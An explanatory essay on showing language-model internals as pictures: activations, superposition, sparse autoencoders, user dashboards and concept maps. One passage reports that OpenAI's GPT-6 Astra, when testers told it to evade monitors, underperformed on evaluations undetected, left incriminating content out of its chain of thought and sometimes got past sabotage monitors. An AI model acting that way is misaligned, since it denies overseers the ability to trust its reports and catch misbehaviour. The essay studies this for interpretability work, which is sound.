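# Showing a language model's internal activity as pictures instead of text

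## How a language model produces text and what stays hidden

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, but their users see only the finished words. To produce each word, the model computes a very large quantity of intermediate numbers. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers how a network arrives at its output. They can now interpret some of them, and they and interface designers have displayed the results as maps of concepts, gauges, grids of words and diagrams of arrows. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed the existing interfaces in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* and found that most serve expert auditors rather than ordinary users.

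What a picture of a model's internal activity can show depends on what the numbers behind it are. The short prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" is enough to introduce them. It comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets people without a technical background look inside a model.

### From prompt to next token

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Short common words usually make one token each, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four, the last of which is "um". The seven words of the prompt become ten tokens. Other models split the same text differently.

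Each token then becomes a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model of the same family, the list is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The list that the model holds at one layer for one token is an activation. The sequence of activations at one token position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Each layer adds something to the list and passes on the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

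h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the activation entering the layer, and MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms each position separately. After 32 layers, an activation is the token's original list of numbers plus 64 additions, 32 from attention and 32 from MLPs. This additive structure is a large part of why researchers can break the computation into parts.

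Attention moves information between positions. At the token "of", the starting list contains nothing about the Colosseum. An attention head (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each layer) computes a "query" from the activation at "of" and a "key" from the activation at every position it can use. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products to get a matching score for each position. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to blend a third set of lists, the "values", into an update for "of". Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so no activation at "The" can hold anything about the Colosseum, at any layer, while the activation at "um" can hold the whole name. Barez and colleagues write that MLPs often recall facts, so one would expect the step from the building to the city to happen there.

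The final output step turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. For the Colosseum prompt, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produces the token "Rome". The model computes a prediction at every position, including one for what might follow "The". The chat program uses only the last prediction, appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) animates this loop for school students and other beginners, using recorded runs of several open models.

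When the program picks a token, the user sees that token but not the probabilities the model gave to each of about 128,000 candidates. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of models that reason without writing, describes a broader loss in which decoding discards whatever the activation represented beyond the chosen word, such as a real ambiguity about the next step. This is true of the text but too strong a claim about the model, because attention at later positions can still draw on what earlier positions computed in the layers below, which the user can't see. The software stores the keys and values from those positions in the KV cache so that it need not compute them twice.

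Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before they answer. This text consists of tokens too, so the computation behind each token stays hidden. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues for treating these tokens as a state, the partial result that one run of the model passes to the next, rather than a log of the computation. Very different computations can end in the same state. On this view, a token matters for how the model uses it in later runs, which may differ from what it means to a human reader.

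### Directions and steering

People can't interpret a list of 4,096 numbers just by looking at it. Researchers usually treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the numbers that tend to go with one concept or trait. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers have found directions for refusal, sentiment, truth and political belief, as well as for traits such as sycophancy.

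In a two-dimensional example, an activation is (3, 1) and the direction for a concept is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results measures how far the activation points along the direction: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding the direction to the activation twice strengthens the concept. The activation becomes (4.2, 2.6), and the measurement rises to 4.6. Steering means adding or removing a direction in this way to change what the model writes next.

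A concept may not have a direction. Barez and colleagues separate a strong claim, that directions are the best description of every concept in a model, from a weak one, that they adequately describe some concepts. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations, succeed across many models and concepts, and steering often has the intended effect. Both results support the weak claim. The strong claim conflicts with documented cases in which the model's representation is not a straight line. Even if a direction makes a model refuse more or less often, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

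### Superposition

A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number. Researchers have repeatedly found neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, so a display can't simply label each neuron with one concept. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

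*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which three concepts are stored in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero, as a common type of artificial neuron does, gives exactly the right values, t for the first concept and zero for the others. But if all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it would be if none were present, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart. The arrangement therefore works well when concepts seldom occur together, as in ordinary text, where any given passage involves very few of the concepts a model can represent.

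The geometry of superposition is more certain than the extent to which real models use it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which showed the effect in small trained networks, predicts that superposition also occurs in real models but treats the particular arrangements of directions as much less certain to carry over. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed responses do not prove it, since two concepts at right angles to each other also produce mixed neurons if the pair is turned by 45 degrees, without any crowding. Either way, a display with one light per neuron does not have one meaning per light. Many displays therefore start from directions, often from a large dictionary of them that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned.

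### How much a screen leaves out

Any display has to be very selective, as some arithmetic shows. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. A predictable token carries far less, about 0.15 bits for "Rome" if the model gave it a probability of 0.9.

For the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the count runs as follows:

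| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One token of text | log₂ 128,000 | about 17 bits |
| One activation | 4,096 numbers × 16 bits | 65,536 bits |
| All layers, one token | 32 × 65,536 bits | about 2.1 million bits |

The figure in the last row is over 120,000 times the figure in the first. A display that gave each number one pixel would fill an ordinary high-definition screen (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) partway through the sixteenth token. By the same count, the largest model of the family, with 126 layers of 16,384 numbers, needs about 33 million bits per token. The count also leaves out some values, such as the 14,336 inside the MLP in each layer of the 8B model. So a designer can show only a tiny part of the internal activity or a severe summary of it.

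Arguments that text is a narrow channel often compare the number of bits in a token with the number in an activation. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for one activation of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of about 2,700 to one. It is easy to read too much into these figures, because they measure storage and not usable meaning. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which proposes passing the output of software tools to a model as vectors, states the conditions for such calculations. A vector's capacity is the number of its *effective* coordinates times the bits that each can reliably hold, and the formula assumes that every combination of values can occur.

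Not all of these activation patterns can occur in a working model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the activations of unrelated tokens tend to point in similar directions and that a few coordinates take on unusually large values. Neighbouring layers also repeat each other, since each one passes on the sum it received. Once the model is fixed, the prompt determines every activation. Ten tokens can encode at most 170 bits, so the 21 million bits of activations that the 8B model computes for the Colosseum prompt contain at most 170 bits of information about which prompt it was. The activations add the model's intermediate work, which consists of facts recalled from training, candidates weighed and the beginnings of an answer.

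*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in the activations of Llama 3.2-1B over 262,144 text samples. At each layer, the estimate rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it levelled off later and at a higher value.

Attempts to fill a vector on purpose give the clearest evidence that storage differs from meaning. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) noted that 2,048 numbers at 16 bits could in theory hold about 1,931 tokens, and tested how much of that capacity a model can use. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter in *Progressive Cramming*. They left the model unchanged and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced the start of a book passage without error. They then added a token to the target and adjusted the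 vector again, repeating this until they could get no further. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,438 tokens on average. The vector supplied about 4,400 bits of the information needed to reproduce them, about 7 per cent of its nominal capacity, and the model's ability to predict English supplied the rest.

Then they placed the vector in front of ordinary test material. Multiple-choice accuracy fell moderately even with the original text still in the context, and when the model had to write out its answers, it lost almost all of its ability. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector can make the model produce a particular text without encoding anything the model can use flexibly. These vectors were artificial and tuned from outside the model, and activations that arise when it runs normally may well not have this problem. But a large bit count alone is no reason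 to expect much that a person could see.

### Three distinctions

A display can accompany the text or replace it. If a gauge shows the model's confidence next to the word "Rome", the user can still check the gauge against the word. To understand a picture that conveyed "Rome" without the word, the user would need to have learned a code. Huang and colleagues present internal representations as an alternative medium of communication to the prompt, which is more ambitious than adding a panel to a chat window.

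Huang and colleagues sort interactions with a model's internals into *inspect*, which leaves the model unchanged, *steer*, which shifts its behaviour by a chosen amount, and *edit*, which makes a targeted change to activations or to the model's permanent weights. A mistaken reading of the internals can mislead the user, and if a slider uses that reading to steer the model, the mistake can also change the reply.

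The distinction that causes most trouble is between information that a model contains and information that it uses. Suppose a probe can tell from the activation at "um" that the building stands in Italy, and is right every time. The later layers might still ignore that information and reach "Rome" by another route. Shi and colleagues grade claims about internal concepts on six levels:

1. The activation encodes the concept in some form.
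2. A stated type of decoder can read it accurately.
3. The analysis has recovered the concept's actual direction.
4. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
5. Intervening on the concept changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account predicts cases to which nobody fitted it.

A successful probe reaches only the lower levels. Going further requires changing the activation and observing the output. Lincroft and colleagues did this with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. They replaced the layer-20 activation at "um" with the one from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model answered "Paris". The output in that prompt therefore depended on the activation at that position. A single patch cannot show whether the model also holds the same information elsewhere, or whether the output would depend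 on the same position in a different pair of prompts.

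## The case for showing internal states, and the case for staying with text

Probes and activation patching are tools for researchers. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argue that chatbot users should also see readings from inside the model. They compare a chatbot to a car or an oven, which has gauges that show its internal state while people use it.

### Instruments for a chatbot

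The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world they deal with. The second is that simplified readings from those models would help users as a speedometer helps a driver. Viégas and Wattenberg treat the first assumption as unsettled. They grant that a language model might be just a haphazard collection of statistics, but point out that researchers who look for interpretable representations often find them. For example, a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello contained a representation of the board. The proposal would still make sense if a network mixed a few readable quantities with a mass of memorised statistics.

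Viégas and Wattenberg expect two groups of readings to be useful almost everywhere. One is the User Model, whatever the network represents about the person it is talking to. Portuguese speakers can see signs of it, because Portuguese usually requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms while advising on clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guess that an internal gender feature had changed its value, though they admit that the behaviour alone doesn't prove it. They add that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the advice on the screen was meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

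The System Model is whatever the network represents about its own behaviour, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction. They chose the term over "self-model" to avoid suggesting consciousness. Their mock-up shows both models in a panel to the left of the conversation, where an orange highlight marks a sudden switch from factual information to a more fictional reply. They think old-fashioned lights and dials would be enough if the readings are single numbers or yes-or-no values.

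Choosing what to show is harder. A coding assistant might estimate a programmer's skill accurately, but showing the estimate would reassure some people and insult others. Viégas and Wattenberg borrow a test from an old saying about speech and ask whether a reading is true, necessary and kind. The reading doesn't have to be stable. The cars drawn on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which shows the driver that the car's picture of the road is imperfect. A chatbot's dashboard could do the same by showing the model's estimate of a user's age flipping between "adult" and "child".

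The comparison with cars is weakest in how we know what a display measures. Everyone agrees what a fuel gauge measures, and a mechanic can check it against the tank. Tesla's engineers designed the model of the road that the screen shows. With a language model, someone first has to find the quantity in the activations and label it, and the label may be wrong. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge this difference but expect it to matter less as researchers get better at interpreting learned models.

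In 2023 Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of a User Model or a System Model in any large system. Their laboratory then built TalkTuner, a prototype panel beside the chat window that shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender and other attributes (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) restated the proposal and could cite this work. It gave dashboards two further purposes. They let users control a system, as the artificial horizon and the altimeter helped early pilots control a plane, and they make rules workable, since a speed limit is of little use to a driver without a speedometer.

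Both versions of the essay consider how a dashboard could backfire. A malicious user could watch the readings while pushing the model towards a harmful state. Viégas and Wattenberg think the benefits outweigh this risk, just as a speedometer is worth having even though it tempts some people to see how fast the car will go. A model might also learn to defeat the instrument, although the readout should normally give people information that the model can't easily use. They suggest that if this advantage were threatened, a social norm could protect it, such as one against telling a robot its own emotions. Such a norm would be hard to keep, because anything people publish about the readings can end up in the training data of later models.

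### Concepts that a user can see and move

Linus Lee, who builds experimental software for reading and writing, started out dissatisfied with typing. In *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind*, he considers whether text prompts are a "coarse and unergonomic" way to communicate with a language model. *A notebook for seeing with language models* (2024) compares chat with the command line, the older way of running a computer by typing instructions, and asks for the equivalent of a graphical interface. Graphical interfaces let people point at and drag objects on the screen instead of memorising commands. In Lee's version, the objects would be concepts that a model has found in a text.

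Lee's main analogy, in *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), is with sound. Once people could describe a sound mathematically as a sum of simple waves, they could take recordings apart, alter the components and build sounds that no natural instrument makes. He thinks features could do for writing what waves did for sound. In his Prism project, he used a sparse autoencoder to split sentences into features. The sentence "A synthesizer produces music very differently than an acoustic instrument" yielded features he lists as "Technical electronics and signal processing" and "Comparison between entities". He then added a feature for discussions about parenthood, and the sentence became "A parent often produces music differently from their children."

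That edit is a fair example of both the promise and the difficulty. The new sentence is fluent and keeps the comparison, but it no longer mentions the synthesizer, so the control did more than add a theme. The analogy with sound is also loose, because splitting a recording into waves is exact. The same recording always gives the same components, which add up to the original. A sparse autoencoder only approximates an activation, using a dictionary that depends on its training. Huang and colleagues note that one concept can split into several as the dictionary grows. Prism also worked on a small model that turns each sentence into one list of numbers, not on a chatbot.

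Lee imagined a whole family of displays built on such features:

- A heat map colours a document wherever a chosen feature is active. A screenshot of Prism shows the opening of *Moby-Dick* with a water-related feature selected and the sentences about sailing, the ocean and Manhattan's waterfront in yellow.
- A concept spectrogram is a coloured bar that a reader could pull in from the edge of a phone screen. Each column would follow one quality, such as sentiment or narrative tension, through the story.
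- A "semantic diff" shows how a passage would change if the writer turned one quality up or down. It could fan out alternative sentences like playing cards, or mark each word as more or less likely in a more figurative version.
- A concept library would let people share features for a tone or a narrative voice, as musicians share synthesizer sounds.

The notebook combines several of these ideas. A user writes down a thought, and related documents appear around it. Hovering over a document shows which part of the thought brought it up, and hovering over a concept shows which documents share it. The user can also group several concepts into a new one, name it, and plot how prominent it has been in the collection over time. Lee presented the notebook as an early design exploration, and the spectrogram is a sketch.

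Lee's user mostly wants to use the model to learn about documents, whereas a dashboard's user wants to learn about the model. This makes mistakes easier for Lee's user to catch. If the water feature lights up over a sentence about banking, a reader of *Moby-Dick* sees at once that something is wrong. A gauge for "fiction" is harder to check during a conversation about an unfamiliar subject.

Lee acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that a model's space of meaning has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and people struggle with more than three or four. He suggests that the answer may be a new notation, either icons for particular concepts or a more abstract system of symbols, but writes that he doesn't yet know what would represent thought better than a text prompt.

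### A design space for working with internals

Huang and colleagues generalise these proposals as neural representation interaction, their term for interaction that lets users interpret and direct a model's internal representations. They place it in a series with earlier ways of working with computers, which used on-screen objects, physical objects and even living microorganisms. To map the possibilities, they use General Morphological Analysis, which splits a problem into a few dimensions, lists the values each can take and considers every combination. Their four dimensions appear below, with TalkTuner as the example.

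| Dimension | What it records | Possible values | TalkTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user does | inspect, steer, edit | inspect, steer |
| Target | Which part of the model the tool reads or changes | activations, components, circuits, parameters | activations |
| Referent | What that part stands for | concept, computation, user information, behaviour | user information |
| Purpose | What the user wants from it | mechanistic understanding, sensemaking, decision support, auditing, control | control, auditing |

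A component here is an architectural unit such as an attention head, a circuit is a small part of the network that carries out one behaviour, and the parameters are the permanent weights. The scheme allows 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations of one value from each dimension. Huang and colleagues rule out steering through parameters, which removes 20 of them. The gaps among existing interfaces are more useful to know than the number of combinations. Of the eleven interfaces they classify, eight work on activations and none on parameters, and only TalkTuner deals with what the model represents about its user.

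Only three of the eleven examples are for lay users: TalkTuner and two versions of Neural Transparency, which draws a custom chatbot's predicted traits as a sunburst, a chart of concentric rings. The list isn't exhaustive, so this proportion doesn't show how common such tools are. Each of the three shares at least one author with the survey, so work for lay users seems to come from a very small group of people.

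Huang and colleagues describe several imaginary applications to show what the empty parts of the map might hold. One of these, Latent Mirror, extends TalkTuner from a single conversation to months or years of use. In the example, a user notices that an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walking routes, and asks why. The application searches the history for relevant passages and looks for internal features associated with the pattern. Its proposed explanation is that the model has inferred a chronic health condition, and it displays the passage that probably led to the inference, where the user mentioned a symptom only once. The user can then suppress the inferred feature and compare the assistant's suggestions before and after.

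The comparison at the end is the best part of the design because it tests whether the feature affects the reply, rather than leaving the user with a plausible but untested explanation. But an activation exists only while the model is processing text, so an inference can last for months only if the system stores something and feeds it back in. If it stores notes in plain language, searching them might reveal the same symptom without interpretability. Latent Mirror would be most valuable where no note mentions an illness and the model infers one again each time from scattered details. Nobody has built it, and keeping a record of such inferences would raise privacy questions.

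### What written reasoning leaves out

Asking a model why it gave a reply, or reading its chain of thought, is simpler than examining its internal activity. The strongest reason to examine that activity anyway is that the written reasoning may omit what drove the answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that rejects a candidate for "limited leadership potential" when the decision was based on the candidate's name, a career gap or the prestige of a university. The explanation reads well, and a recruiter can't tell from the text that it is wrong.

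OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer monitoring the model is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a code within innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

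These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. They show that a chain of thought can leave out something important, but not how often this happens when someone asks an ordinary question. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The company still monitors chains of thought and calls keeping them monitorable a core goal of its research, but it concludes that auditors also need other techniques.

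In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of watching AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. A model with this design does more work between written tokens, where a reader can't follow it. The safety experts Fortune consulted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps.

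These arguments support reading a model's internals, but they don't by themselves support showing them as pictures. A second model can turn activations into sentences for an auditor to read, as natural language autoencoders do. A picture can also be ordinary model output. *Re-imagining AI Interfaces* proposes that an assistant answer a question about photosynthesis with a diagram of sunlight, chloroplasts, glucose and oxygen that grows as the user asks more. Such a diagram could leave out just as much as a paragraph. The case for a visual display therefore depends on the benefits of the visual form itself. People can glance at a gauge in less time than it takes to read a paragraph, and it can stay in view as the conversation continues.

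OpenAI's conclusion is also about auditing, which is done by specialists with time and tools, so it doesn't easily extend to a panel that millions of people watch while asking everyday questions.

### What words can do that gauges can't

Viégas and Wattenberg consider the objection that language is already infinitely expressive. They reply that people also rely on smiles and drumming fingers to understand each other, and would probably learn to read similar signals from a machine. This is a good reply, but it only supports using such signals alongside language, since almost everyone would still want words for something like legal advice.

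A chatbot might write, "Take the tablets with food, unless you are on blood thinners, in which case ask your doctor first, because the two can interact." A row of gauges might correctly show that the concepts of medicine, food, blood thinners and risk are all active, but the same readings would fit a sentence advising people on blood thinners to go ahead and everyone else to ask a doctor. The model may well represent the condition and the reason somewhere in its activations, but a gauge for each concept can't show them. Lee's example has the same limitation. From "Comparison between entities", a reader can learn that the sentence compares two things, but not what they are or how they differ.

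Pictures can express such relations if people agree on conventions. A red bar across a cigarette means "no", and the branches of a flow chart mean "if". But most flow charts have words in the boxes, and readers would have to learn a richer notation of the kind Lee suggests. If that means learning symbols with fixed meanings and rules for combining them, the notation is a written language, and far fewer people can read it than can read English.

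Text also lets someone who doesn't understand a reply ask what a term means, request an example or object that the advice doesn't fit their case. A user can't ask a dial why it shows a particular reading. This advantage of text is smaller than it seems, because the model's explanation of its own answer is more text of the same kind and may omit the same things. With a display that has controls, the user can change one internal quantity and see whether the reply changes. This tests a cause more directly than asking the model does, but only for the quantities that the designer chose to expose.

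Above all, people come to a chatbot for an answer, and a reading of its confidence is useful only once they have one. Huang and colleagues report that lay users generally prefer signals about confidence and context to an understanding of the model's internals, because they want to know how far to trust the model and how to stay in control. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier attempts to explain AI systems to users often had a negligible effect on over-reliance. Designers can't assume that a new display will do better. In *Inside the Black Box*, Weaver (2025) reports that participants in a Harvard workshop on interpretability raised a related concern, that interfaces often simplify a complex system in ways that obscure it.

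Text is also easier to add to products, which Viégas and Wattenberg count as an obstacle to their proposal. Developers can send text to a web page, a messaging service or a voice system with almost no extra work. A dashboard needs a second stream of data from the company that runs the model, and every product that uses the model needs a place to display the dashboard.

### Whether any prototype replaces text

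Viégas and Wattenberg call dialogue extremely expressive and want a display alongside it, not a replacement for it. Their laboratory built such a display in TalkTuner, which, as Weaver describes it, puts its readings and sliders on the left-hand side of the app. The sunburst displays also accompany a chatbot. Assistant Axis, a research demonstration on Huang and colleagues' list, shows two versions of a chat, one with certain activations limited, so that people can compare what the model writes. Prism's highlighter colours text that the reader still reads. Even the imaginary Latent Mirror begins with a question in words and supports its answer with quotations. None of these tools presents a language model's answer as a picture of its internal state.

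The case for using pictures is stronger with image generators, at least for input. *Painting with concepts*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a tool built on the image generator SDXL-Turbo. At the layer Goodfire uses, the model divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and holds a list of numbers for each. Goodfire breaks those lists down into features, which represent concepts that a user can paint onto a canvas. Painting a concept can replace a typed description, and it suits the task because "slightly to the left of the tree" is easier to point at than to write. The user also wants a picture, so the result doesn't need to be translated into words.

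## Pictures of raw activity and maps of concepts

The most direct way to picture a language model's internal activity is to draw the raw numbers and leave the interpretation to the viewer. A newcomer to interpretability did this for Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and posted the results online. Each image fits the whole model on one page. The left side shows attention weights, with one row for each of the 32 layers. The right side has 64 rows, which alternate between the residual stream and the activations inside each MLP. One image shows the model processing "2+2=", another "William Shakespeare was born in the year", and a third the nonsense sentence "blue pencils fly over moonlit toasters".

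### Drawing every number

A viewer can compare the three images and see which layers hold large numbers, but can't tell what a bright spot represents. A spot's position within its row means little, because the order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons in one layer, along with the weights into and out of them, would rearrange that row of the image without changing the text the model writes.

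The image also leaves a lot out. Its maker shrank each row to fit a width of 1,000 pixels, keeping only the largest number in each group. The residual stream of Llama-2-7B is 4,096 numbers wide, so each pixel in its rows represents at least four of them. If the maker compared the numbers with their signs included, a group of −9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.2, losing the strongest value. The maker thought the result was pretty but probably not much use for interpretability, which seems right.

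*LLM Brainscan* (2026), a gallery piece by Ben Swift at the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, avoids the shrinking by using a model small enough to fit the screen. An 8K display has 7,680 × 4,320 pixels, about 33 million, and the model has roughly 30 million weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Each weight gets one pixel, blue if the weight is negative and orange if it is positive, and brighter the further the weight is from zero. A strip along the bottom shows the model's text as it writes. The model keeps training throughout the exhibition, and visitors can speak into a microphone to steer its replies and add to the text it learns from.

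These pixels show weights, not activations. A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so a display like this for a chatbot would look the same whatever anyone typed. Showing a model with 8 billion weights would take about 240 such screens.

During training, the displayed weights change from random speckle on Monday to the beginnings of horizontal bands by Wednesday. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics, visitors can see parts of the network learn at different speeds, which the usual curve of falling error doesn't show. But the weights take on their overall structure within the first day and change little afterwards, while the text improves all week, from half-formed words to fluent prose. So most of the model's progress in English comes from changes that are hard to see in the picture.

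### Rewriting an activation as features

A concept map is meant to show meanings instead of raw numbers. It usually starts with dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes this method as explaining many dense lists of numbers as combinations of a few unknown vectors. Researchers first used it on natural images, and the vectors it recovered served as a model of neurons in the brain. When researchers apply it to a language model, the artificial neurons are instead the data to be explained.

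The tool that does this is generally a sparse autoencoder. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, write it as two steps:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and z is a much longer list with one number per feature. The function f typically sets negative numbers to zero. The second step multiplies each number in z by its feature's direction and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation. The autoencoder in ConceptViz turns 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, into 16,384, nearly all of them zero for any one token.

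Training adjusts the W and b values to make a total like this one as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the K features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of features without any of them having to be interpretable.

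Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A strength of 4.95 would score slightly better than 5, because it lowers the penalty by 0.005 and raises the error by only 0.0025. A display of these strengths will therefore tend to show them a little too low. Some autoencoders avoid this by limiting how many features can be active at once, instead of penalising their strengths.

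### Where the labels come from

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Li and colleagues took labels that GPT-4o-mini had written this way for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

A map can hide errors in its labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) labels 36,864 features of a small model, SmolLM2, by giving GPT5-mini the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly, with the active word inside double angle brackets. Several of the labels describe the brackets. One feature supposedly captures interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and the map has a small group for placeholder markers of this kind, which the paper presents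 as a finding. Some of the original text may have contained such brackets, but GPT5-mini probably mistook the highlighting for part of the text. If so, this part of the map reflects how the labels were made rather than what SmolLM2 represents.

ConceptViz has a good way to catch bad labels. For each feature, it ranks sample passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how close their meaning is to the label, then plots the two rankings against each other. If the label fits, the samples lie roughly along a diagonal. In one example, a user searched for "plant" and found feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One sample, which used "plant" to mean a factory, was far off the diagonal because it activated the feature strongly but its meaning was unlike the label. The feature seems to track the word as well as the botanical idea. The user then steered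 the model along the feature's direction as it continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Turning the feature up produced more botanical vocabulary, and turning it down moved the text away from plants.

Before finding the factory, the user had reached feature 983 by zooming in on a map, from a broad scientific region to a cluster about the environment. A red pin marked the search term, and the map highlighted matching features. ConceptViz put the feature in that cluster because of its label. It converts each label into 3,072 numbers that represent the label's meaning, and places features with similar labels close together. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also place features by their labels. On such maps, two features can be neighbours because GPT-4o-mini or GPT5-mini described them in similar words, even if their directions in the model have little in common. The maps work well for finding features,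 but they are weak evidence about how the model organises its concepts.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer. The tool uses labels to choose features that match a list of concepts, such as foods or animals, but compares those features by their directions in the model's activation space. A bad label can still put the wrong feature on the map or leave the right one out.

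### What gets lost on a flat screen

The tool has to reduce thousands of dimensions to two, whether the positions come from labels or directions. Most of these maps use UMAP, which finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space (15 of them in ConceptViz) and then arranges the points on a plane to keep neighbours close, though it often can't keep them all close.

A flat map can't always preserve the distances between concepts. Suppose four concepts are all equally different from one another, so that the distance between any two is 1. In three dimensions, they can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges. On a plane, three of them can form an equilateral triangle, but the only point equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is just 0.58 from each. Putting the fourth concept there makes it look as if it connects the others. Putting all four at the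 corners of a square keeps the sides at 1 but makes the diagonals about 1.41, so each concept appears to have two close relatives and one distant one.

The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, up to 2,305 points can all be equally far apart. Two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so unrelated features tend to be similar distances apart. A flat map has to place some of these pairs side by side and others at opposite edges. The gaps between distant clusters therefore carry little information, and the axes of a UMAP plot have no meaning.

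Yan and colleagues also found errors in short distances. Three features in one model all relate to music albums, and two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorts how close they are. To address this, they add a second view called a ball mapper. It covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws one dot for each ball, and joins two dots if their balls share a feature. By default, a ball holds at most five features. One dot contains features for sugar, honey and bees, and lies on the border between food and animals.

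The links in a ball mapper come from the original space, so they are more trustworthy than distances on the UMAP plot. The positions of the dots are no more trustworthy than those distances. In one layout, each dot sits at the average UMAP position of its features, so its position has the same errors that the links were meant to correct.

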